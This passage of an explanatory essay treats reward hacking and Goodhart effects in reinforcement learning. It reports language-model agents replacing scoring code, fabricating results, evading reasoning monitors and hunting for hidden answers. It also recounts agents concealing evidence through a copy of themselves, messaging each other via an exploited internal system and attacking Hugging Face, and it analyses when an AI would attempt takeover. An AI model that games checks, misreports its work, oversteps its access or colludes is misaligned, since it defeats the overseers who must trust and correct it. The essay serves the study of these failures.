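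Exact argmax over the original model's attempts, with ties broken at random, would return the exploit only 0.9% of the time, because every passing attempt scores 1. Training makes the exploit more common because it keeps favouring whichever strategy passes more reliably. If honest attempts also passed 90% of the time, training would not favour the exploit. In this example, training therefore teaches a model to exploit tests mainly on tasks it cannot yet solve.

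### Why the true reward can rise and then fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses geometry to explain why training on a proxy can help at first and then do harm. It represents each policy as a point given by its occupancy measure, the same frequencies of states and actions that Laidlaw and colleagues compared, with later steps counting for less. These points fill a polytope, a flat-sided solid whose corners are policies that never act at random. A policy's total reward is linear in these frequencies, so some corner always has the highest proxy reward.

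Training usually starts inside the polytope and roughly follows the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. When the path reaches a side of the polytope, it must turn along that side, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

Suppose the policies fill a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (5, 0) and (0, 10). The proxy is x and the true reward is x + y. Training starts at (1, 2), where the true reward is 3, and increases x until the policy reaches the edge at (4, 2), where the true reward is 6. Increasing x further means moving along the edge, which lowers y by two units for each unit of x. Training ends at the corner (5, 0), where the true reward is 5. The true reward starts to fall at (4, 2), before the proxy reaches its maximum, so the harm does not depend on reaching the exact maximum.

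Each turn also brings the path closer to a right angle with the proxy's direction. The proxy then rises more slowly, and continuing along the path is more likely to lower the true reward. This is why the fall in true reward tends to come late in training.

Karwowski and colleagues measured how often continuing to optimize a proxy lowers the true reward in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated problems. They drew a true reward at random and made proxies by blending it with a second random reward. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward ended below its earlier peak. Falls were less likely when the proxy was close to the true reward, and less severe when agents gave little weight to distant rewards.

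They also give a rule for when to stop. If a developer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, training should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its fastest possible gain. Beyond that point, the path has turned so far that continuing would lower some reward within θ of the proxy, and that reward could be the true one. In the triangle, θ is 45 degrees, so the threshold is 0.71. The proxy gains 1 per unit on the way to the edge and 0.45 along it, so the rule stops training at (4, 2), where the true reward peaks.

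The stopping rule prevented a fall in every experiment, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it has to guard against the worst true reward the developer cannot exclude. If the true reward in the triangle were 4x + y, only 14 degrees from the proxy, it would keep rising along the edge from 18 to 20, but a developer who knew only the 45-degree limit would still stop at 18. If the limit is smaller than the actual angle, the rule no longer guarantees that the true reward won't fall. Nobody can easily supply such a limit for a language model, although Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall there.

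### Cheating by language-model agents

Older agents found loopholes without any representation of what their designers wanted. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues describe an agent that steered a boat in circles to keep hitting targets instead of finishing a race. Another agent was meant to stack a red block on a blue one, but it was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the block over. The researchers warn that a better learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a worse one would miss.

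Language models often exploit loopholes in a task even when they can correctly report that this isn't what people want. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, describes how OpenAI's reasoning model o3 copied answers the scorer had already computed, interfered with timers and replaced scoring code. METR asked o3 ten times whether one such plan matched the user's intention, and it answered no every time.

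METR found that an earlier version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on a broad set of software and reasoning tasks. It cheated more than 43 times as often on a set of AI research tasks, where it could see the whole scoring function. On one of those tasks, it eventually cheated in every run. METR probably missed some cases, since its two detection methods often disagreed.

METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. The cheating distorted METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable. OpenAI acknowledges in its system card, as quoted by R&D World, "instances of the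 model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results."

Agents also search for official solutions that aren't available. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave current coding models from several developers 20 hard tasks from large open-source projects. Gui removed later versions of the code and blocked the internet so that the models couldn't get the official solutions. Nearly every model still tried to find them. The models usually began honestly, but when stuck they searched the project's version history, then the raw storage behind it and finally the rest of the computer.

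Gui calls this a shortcut that models learned in training environments that leaked the answers. That is plausible, but the study did not compare models before and after such training. The models also could not have known beforehand that the search would fail. Some of the searches may have been innocent. Gui's most serious category includes listing installed software, a normal step in fixing a broken build, and several tasks concerned builds.

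### What raises and lowers the rate

The best evidence that reinforcement learning contributes to specification gaming comes from comparing related models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested four pairs of open models, where one model in each pair had received further reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The eight test settings included one where a salesperson can meet a quota by recording an invalid sale. The further training raised the rate of exploitation by 32% to 170%. The average rise was 301% in coding settings and 43% elsewhere, which is consistent with such training using many coding tasks. Part of the rise may reflect greater skill, because some of the earlier models could not get far enough in a task to cheat.

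Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, compared two models built on the same base. DeepSeek-V3 took shortcuts in 0.6% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned mainly through reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate of the 13 models, at zero, but models that rarely took shortcuts on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions, as one would expect if exploits raise a model's score mainly on tasks it can't solve honestly.

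Longer training may increase reward hacking. Rogero's 2026 survey for MIRI, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research taught o3 that its grader's criteria differed from its human instructions. As training went on, the model increasingly followed the grader's criteria. Having a model reason longer when it is used has a weaker effect. Every model that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested cheated more at high reasoning effort than at low effort, but the difference was within the margin of error for half of them.

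Studies disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero cites two that mostly found they do, with exceptions for GPT models in one and Claude models in the other. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found that weaker models cheat more. Agents were asked to build 30 programs, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. They could run tests of individual features but not the hidden tests, which combined those features. Nearly all the agents passed the visible tests, but weaker models failed more of the hidden ones.

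The gap between the two pass rates also grew with program size. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code, though program size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Letting agents keep revising did not close the gap, and the worst gaps often widened. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is too broad. One agent did write a 2,900-line "compiler" that only memorized the test inputs, but an agent may also pass tests of single features and then fail to make them work together because the task is hard. That would explain why stronger models had smaller gaps in this study while other studies found that stronger models cheated more.

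Asking a model not to cheat has had mixed results. In METR's test of o3 on one task, the model planned to cheat in 80% of 20 runs. The rate stayed at 80% when METR told the model not to cheat, and rose to 95% when METR told it to use only methods the task's designer probably intended. Telling it that the work would help Alzheimer's research lowered the rate to 70%, a difference of two runs. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues reduced cheating more by forbidding a specific exploit or letting the model give up, but did not eliminate it.

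Closing the loopholes works better. Thaman cut the exploit rate by 88%, or 5.7 percentage points, with simple changes to the environment, such as removing access to the grader's files, and the models still completed as many tasks as before. But after Gui removed the answers, models kept looking for them, which suggests that closing loopholes stops cheating from succeeding without removing the inclination to cheat.

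### Which kind of Goodhart effect this is

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts cases by what the model exploits. A model may exaggerate surface features that raise its score, such as length or flattery. It may also invent reasoning to accompany an answer, exploit a judge's weaknesses, or tamper with tests and tools. These categories don't correspond one-to-one with Garrabrant's types, and the table gives the closest fit for several cases.

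| Case | What goes wrong | Closest type |
|---|---|---|
| Boat circling to hit targets | Hitting targets goes with racing well, until the number of hits gets very high | Extremal |
| ChatGPT mentioning goblins again and again | A small sign of a playful style becomes an obsession | Extremal |
| Copying the answer or replacing the scorer | The score rises without any improvement in the code | Causal |
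| Hiding misconduct or evading a monitor | The model works against the people judging it | Adversarial |
| Features that work only separately | The tests leave out part of the job | Regressional, unless the agent exploits the omission |

Training can exaggerate a feature without any search, as the goblin case shows. Rogero recounts that OpenAI trained a model with a reward for a "Nerdy" personality, which happened to favour answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The model learned to mention them, OpenAI used its answers to train later models, and the habit grew. Another example is the long, list-filled answers that Eisenstein and colleagues produced with their reward models.

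Most cheating by coding agents is better described as causal than as extremal. Passing tests normally shows that code works because working code makes the tests pass, but an agent that changes the scorer can pass whether or not its code works. The case is also adversarial if the agent understands the test and works around it, as o3 did. A pass-or-fail score gives the agent no quantity to push to an extreme, so these cases are weak evidence for edge instantiation. Gui's models behaved more like agents that accept anything that passes, and they turned to exploits when they could not pass honestly.

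When a score is open-ended, such as a program's speed, tampering can produce extreme values. One of o3's programs appeared to run almost infinitely fast because it had skipped the calculation and disabled part of the timing. METR found many such cases by looking for implausibly high scores, which no longer meant good work. This fits extremal Goodhart, even though the high scores came from tampering.

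### Whether the harm will stay limited

Most known cases of cheating have spoiled a benchmark or produced code that didn't work, which is much less serious than the catastrophe in Marklund and colleagues' theorem. In 2025, METR called the cheating it had seen relatively benign, because the programs usually failed in obvious ways and the models described what they were doing. Cheating also annoys customers, which gives developers a commercial reason to fix it.

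METR also found it partly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies, such as a systematic pursuit of power. METR credits OpenAI for monitoring its internal use of the model and for not training against the model's written reasoning, since such training could teach the model to hide its intentions. But METR would worry more if future models showed much less misconduct, because they might have learned to avoid detection. In some incidents OpenAI reported to METR, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

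Detecting cheating may depend heavily on reading a model's written reasoning. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a small network that caught 83% of cheating runs while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones. Without the agents' written reasoning, it caught 9%, and a version trained only on actions caught 23%. Larger language models used as judges lost less without the reasoning, with their detection rate falling from 62% to 44%. Researchers had instructed the agents in these runs to cheat, so the figures may differ for agents that cheat unprompted.

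Punishing cheating could also make it harder to detect. Rogero cites OpenAI research in which models penalized by a monitor of their reasoning learned to disguise that reasoning and kept cheating. METR recommends using monitors to find exploits and then repairing the scoring function instead of penalizing the model.

The strongest evidence that the harm may grow is an incident in July 2026. Rogero describes how OpenAI models carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, and on several other victims, apparently to cheat on tests. For more than two months before that, the models had been exploiting one of OpenAI's internal systems, at first to send messages to one another. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed. The models went this far even though a pass-or-fail test had seemed to limit what they could gain.

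Learning to cheat may also make a model behave worse in other ways. According to Rogero, Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat in training became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable reduced this effect, though the method has known gaps. METR is also concerned that cheating could slow automated work on alignment more than automated work on capabilities. Progress on capabilities is often easy to score, for example by how fast a program runs, while progress on alignment is not.

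## How much of the value-fragility argument survives without argmax

Reward hacking in today's systems mostly spoils benchmarks and code. The fear that a far more capable system would ruin everything relies on a further claim, that human value is fragile. Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that a future not shaped by goals that reliably inherit human morals in detail will contain almost nothing of worth. He thought that losing a single component of human value, such as boredom, could be enough to cause this. He also suggested that if someone began to mutate an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness, the value that an AI created from it would fall rapidly.

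The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers extremal Goodhart the closest thing to a formal argument that value is fragile. Two similar value systems agree about the options people normally consider, but may disagree in the much larger space that a powerful search covers. The best option according to the slightly wrong values would then be worth about as much as a random arrangement of matter, which is almost nothing. Kwa and Thomas proved that a collapse of this kind happens when errors are independent and heavy-tailed, but not when they are independent and light-tailed. Carlsmith likewise says that the argument needs a better account of when and why the agreement breaks down.

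### Wrong by a little, or wrong in a few places

Grace objects that removing a whole component of a value system is not a small error. Grace also could not describe a value system close enough to a human one to come out of a lot of training that would still be a disaster. An AI that cared slightly too much about satisfaction relative to joy does not sound disastrous.

Values can be slightly wrong in two ways, and argmax is dangerous with only one of them. Suppose that the proxy U is within ε of the true value V for every possible option. If x̂ is the option with the highest U and x* is the best option, then

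V(x̂) ≥ U(x̂) − ε ≥ U(x*) − ε ≥ V(x*) − 2ε

If a proxy for value on a scale from 0 to 1 is never off by more than 0.01, even an agent that takes the proxy's exact maximum over every arrangement of matter in the universe gets within 0.02 of the best possible true value.

A proxy can also be right almost everywhere and very wrong in a few places. For example, a reward model might score ordinary situations correctly but give the highest score when an AI has tampered with the cameras so that everything looks fine. A maximizer would choose the tampering even if the model's average error were tiny. Most people who defend value fragility have errors like this in mind, so Grace's examples do not address their argument.

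Grace allows one exception to the view that trained AIs make only small errors. An AI that understood its situation might pretend to have the intended values until its developers released it, while its real values could be almost anything. That would be a serious problem, but it would not depend on small errors being catastrophic.

### The differences between people

Grace argues that human values occupy a region rather than a single point, and that even one person might arrive at different values depending on how their reflection went. An AI whose values fell inside that region would be no worse, in expectation, than letting some other human decide the long-run future. Anyone predicting doom therefore has to show that training cannot get an AI's values close enough, and nobody knows how close is enough.

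Carlsmith uses the same variation to challenge the fragility argument. Nothing in the argument limits it to AI, so it should also apply to two people with slightly different values. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. They agree about most everyday choices, but their ideal futures are a universe full of bliss and an empty one. Carlsmith cites Scott Alexander's comparison to San Francisco Bay Area train lines, which share a route through the city before ending on opposite sides of the map. If the argument holds without qualification, then by almost anyone's values, other people's ideal futures are nearly worthless, and perhaps so is the ideal future of their own later self.

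Some people will accept that conclusion. Anyone who rejects it has to explain why differences among humans are tolerable, and the explanation might also cover some AIs. One possible explanation is that an agent gives some weight to what others want. In the earlier example of dividing ten hours, an activity gets 1% of the hours if the agent puts a 1% weight on the logarithm of the time spent on it, but none if the 1% weight is on the time itself. A small amount of concern for people could therefore be worth a lot or nothing, depending on whether the agent's other wants have diminishing returns.

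### Catastrophe under any strong optimizer

None of these arguments settles whether the agent has to use argmax. Cross and colleagues address that directly by defining an optimizer broadly. Their optimizer starts from some distribution over all states of the world. As its power grows, the average proxy score never falls, and nearly all the probability eventually goes to states whose scores are close to the highest possible. Argmax and an exponential tilt both meet this definition, but a quantilizer meets it only if q shrinks toward zero.

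They call a proxy catastrophic if every such optimizer, from every starting distribution, eventually drives human value to its lowest possible level. Their example is an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach.

| Switch settings | Value to people | Score from a catastrophic proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
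| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Cross and colleagues prove that when people rate no state as perfect, a catastrophic proxy exists as soon as training allows a mistake about even one state. With two switches there are four states, so such a proxy is wrong about a quarter of them. With 20 switches there are more than a million, so a proxy that is right about 99.9999% of them can still be catastrophic. If people do rate some states as perfect, a catastrophic proxy must also be wrong about every one of those, so training can allow more mistakes before such a proxy becomes possible.

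The theorem covers every starting distribution, but the power needed to cause the crash varies greatly between them. The table shows the effect of a tilt of strength β on two starting distributions. In the first, all four settings are equally likely. The second comes from careful signallers, who send both trains straight 90% of the time, turn only train 2 in 6% of cases and only train 1 in about 4%, and cause a crash once in a million.

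| β | Equal chances: crash | Equal chances: average value | Signallers: crash | Signallers: average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 | 1 in a million | 0.868 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 | 3 in a million | 0.898 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.02% | 0.900 |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 0.00 | 2.4% | 0.879 |
| 200 | Over 99.9% | 0.00 | 99.8% | 0.002 |

Moderately tilting the signallers' behaviour toward higher scores on this catastrophic proxy makes the railway run better. A quantilizer that draws from the top 1% of their behaviour does just as well, with an average value of 0.900 and a crash once in 10,000 decisions.

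In a second model, Cross and colleagues let the state of the world vary continuously. Training guarantees that, for states drawn from a test distribution, the proxy differs from the true value by more than some tolerance with probability below δ. However small the tolerance and δ are, some catastrophic proxy still meets this guarantee. The proof constructs one by adding a very thin spike to the true values at the worst state.

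The same test does protect against a limited optimizer. A rule that makes no outcome more than n times as likely as it is under the test distribution selects a badly misjudged state with probability below nδ, regardless of which proxy training produced. If δ is one in a billion, best-of-1,000 selects such a state less than once in a million choices. The guarantee holds only if the agent draws its options from the distribution the developers tested.

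Their third model covers proxies that count everything people care about but trade those things off differently than people do. A restaurant agent, for example, might care about the number of meals and its customers' satisfaction. Cross and colleagues prove that every combination on the frontier, where one quantity can rise only if the other falls, is the top choice of some proxy that increases with both. One such proxy's top choice sacrifices satisfaction completely, but that proxy gives satisfaction so little weight that it is hard to call it a slightly wrong version of what the owner wants.

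### From possible to likely

Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but they say this does not make such proxies likely. The proxy with the thin spike is not a natural one. Estimating the chance of catastrophe would require knowing which proxies training tends to produce. Networks seem to favour simple functions, but simplicity depends on the choice of programming language, and Cross and colleagues note that this choice can make the probability of a given function arbitrarily large or small.

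In a crude example with a million states, a tenth are good, with values spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.9, and the rest are worth 0. The trained proxy scores almost every state correctly but gives a few states, chosen at random, a random score between 0 and 1. With one such mistake, the highest-scoring state is worthless 9% of the time. With ten mistakes it is worthless 59% of the time, and with a hundred, 90% of the time. So if errors are random and scattered, exact argmax usually picks a worthless state, even when the proxy is 99.99% accurate.

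Weaker selection usually avoids this result. With the same hundred mistakes, a quantilizer that draws from the top 1% of states picks a bad one about 0.13% of the time, because only around 13 of the top 10,000 states are bad ones that the proxy overrates. The quantilizer fails when mistakes are common. If the proxy gave its highest score to every state in which someone had tampered with the cameras, and these made up 2% of all states, they would fill the top 1% and the quantilizer would always pick one.

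### How much a designer would have to specify

Marklund and colleagues prove more than an existence result. Their theorem limits what any proxy can achieve under their assumptions. They compare two kinds of ignorance in robots. A humanoid robot with an untrained network for a brain falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary reward function does all it can to reach outcomes that may look nothing like the world as people know it. For a competent agent, a wrong objective is therefore worse than no objective.

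Let t be the value below which they call performance catastrophic, v roughly the value of competently pursuing an arbitrary goal, and p the average chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable single outcome if it tried. To stay above t, the proxy must carry at least

D(t‖v) / p

bits of information about the true reward, where D is the KL divergence, in bits, between two coins that land heads with probabilities t and v. With t = 0.5 and v = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the designer must supply at least 4 billion bits. A person's choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, so that would take 4 billion comparisons. The text that a language model learns from also conveys information about what people value, however, and it counts toward the total.

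Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers. They think describing one acceptable outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the agent would need millions or billions of alternatives in case it couldn't achieve the first. In their formula, D reaches a terabyte only if v is around 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion, which is a very strong assumption about how rare good futures are.

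They expect generalization within groups of similar outcomes to help little, because if one outcome in a group is out of reach, similar ones probably are too. But they assume the groups are independent, which excludes short rules such as "nobody dies" that eliminate bad outcomes in every group at once.

Goldilocks' law, the result that limited optimization can help however little the designer conveys, requires only that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. Part of the explanation is that, when an exponential tilt is very weak, the average of V changes at a rate equal to the covariance of U and V under the baseline. A proxy with even a slightly positive covariance with V therefore helps at first. In the railway example, the covariance is positive for the signallers but slightly negative when all four settings are equally likely, so in the second case the average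 value falls from the start.

Marklund and colleagues' theorem does not cover systems like current language models, which developers train for a limited time and then deploy without further learning, and they leave open what happens with such systems. These systems do not explicitly optimize an outcome after deployment, though they might act as if they did.

### One dangerous amount, or one for each goal

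These theorems concern limits, but people often draw conclusions about real systems from them without noticing the difference. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) state a weak hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, will result in human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true, and stress that it does not predict how much optimization that would require.

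The order of the words "every" and "some" matters here:

- For every wrong goal, there is some amount of optimization that makes it deadly.
- There is some amount of optimization that makes every wrong goal deadly.

The first statement can be true while the second is false. Suppose the railway proxy gives a crash a score of 0.9 + γ instead of 1, which is γ more than the best setting. Starting from the signallers' behaviour, a crash becomes as likely as sending both trains straight when β is about 13.7/γ. That is 137 when γ is 0.1, about 1,370 when it is 0.01 and about 13,700 when it is 0.001. Each of these proxies causes a crash once β is large enough, but no single β is enough for all of them, because γ can be arbitrarily small.

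Developers need to know how much they can optimize their own proxy before further optimization does harm. They would also want to know whether the harm will start small enough to notice. Someone could accept that enough optimization of a proxy would be deadly and still think that AI poses no real danger of extinction, because nobody will optimize that much or because developers will keep correcting the goal as problems appear.

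Kovarik and colleagues doubt that current methods can settle whether a real agent would cause extinction. A useful model would have to include an outcome that represents extinction, things the agent can dismantle for resources, and ways for the agent to get around restrictions, such as copying itself. It also could not treat concepts such as "human" or "harm" as built-in parts of the world. Each requirement makes the model harder to solve. The railway example fails the requirement about concepts, because the crash is one of four labelled states. It is still useful for studying how proxies fail, but it cannot answer the question about extinction.

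### Taking control and what happens afterwards

Fragility also plays a smaller part in the case for expecting an AI takeover than people often assume. Later in 2024, Carlsmith separated what an AI would do with the world after taking control from whether it would try to take control. Fragility matters to the first question because, if it holds, almost any AI that took over would create a future that people consider worthless.

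Even a small difference in value could lead an AI to take over when doing so is very easy. Suppose an AI rates its own ideal future at 1 and a future run by people at 0.99. If it is certain to succeed, and can do so without violating anything else it cares about, the 0.01 difference is reason enough to take control. Carlsmith notes that this reasoning could apply even to a very virtuous AI, unless its values ruled out takeovers as such.

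Fragility matters again when a takeover might fail. If the AI rates a successful takeover at 1 and a failed one at 0, it should try only if its chance of success is higher than its rating of a future run by people. An AI that rates that future at 0.99 would need to be more than 99% sure of success, while one that rates it at 0.01, because its values are fragile with respect to human ones, would try at anything above 1%.

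Softer selection matters most to the argument when takeover is easy. Suppose the AI's reference behaviour is to attempt takeover once in a million decisions, and it chooses by an exponential tilt with β = 10. A gain of 0.01 from takeover raises that rate to only 1.1 in a million, and β would have to be almost 1,400 for an attempt to be as likely as not. A gain of 0.99 raises the rate to about 2%. The easy-takeover argument therefore works without fragile values only if the AI acts on very small advantages, as an exact maximizer does.

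Carlsmith thinks that value fragility also requires fairly extreme optimization when an AI's values are similar to human values. An AI that wants paperclips would create little of value even with modest optimization, but its goal is far from what people want. He finds it much less clear how much optimization it would take to produce a disaster if an AI tried to be helpful, harmless and honest but had slightly odd ideas of all three.

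### Maximizing expected utility without maximizing the proxy

A common objection is that softer selection will not last, because rational agents maximize expected utility. Grace accepts that an incoherent agent has some reason to become more coherent, but notes that nobody knows how strong this pressure is, or whether an agent that repairs its preferences one at a time would end up with a sensible goal. Coherence also does not determine which utility function the agent has. A coherent agent that cares about V and knows that U is noisy will maximize the expected value of V given U. Such an agent prefers an option that scores 5 to one that scores 8 in the earlier example with hard-to-judge options.

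The tilted agent that Marklund and colleagues use for Goldilocks' law is another case. Instead of U, it exactly maximizes λ times its expected score minus its KL divergence from its baseline behaviour. With the signallers as the baseline and λ = 10, a policy that always causes the crash gains 10 from the proxy term and loses 13.8 to the KL term, for a total of −3.8. A policy that always sends both trains straight scores 8.9, and the optimal tilt scores very slightly more. Choosing the option with the highest U would therefore be a mistake under the agent's own objective.

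Strictly speaking, the agent maximizes a utility function over policies rather than expected utility over outcomes, because the KL term depends on the whole distribution. An ordinary expected-utility maximizer, by contrast, never gains by randomizing. The agent's objective is coherent if one accepts that it can care about how it chooses as well as about what happens.

The new objective is still a proxy, and a badly chosen λ can make it dangerous. At λ = 200, always causing the crash scores 186, while always sending both trains straight scores 180. Kovarik and colleagues also describe an argument that a sufficiently powerful agent will get around any restriction, by acting through people, building successors or disabling whatever enforces it. This is a serious worry if the agent's only objective is a high U and its developers impose the restriction from outside. An agent whose own objective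 includes the KL term has no general reason to remove it. It could still exploit whatever the term fails to measure. For instance, if its baseline behaviour already includes launching programs and the divergence does not depend on what they do, it could launch one that maximizes U.
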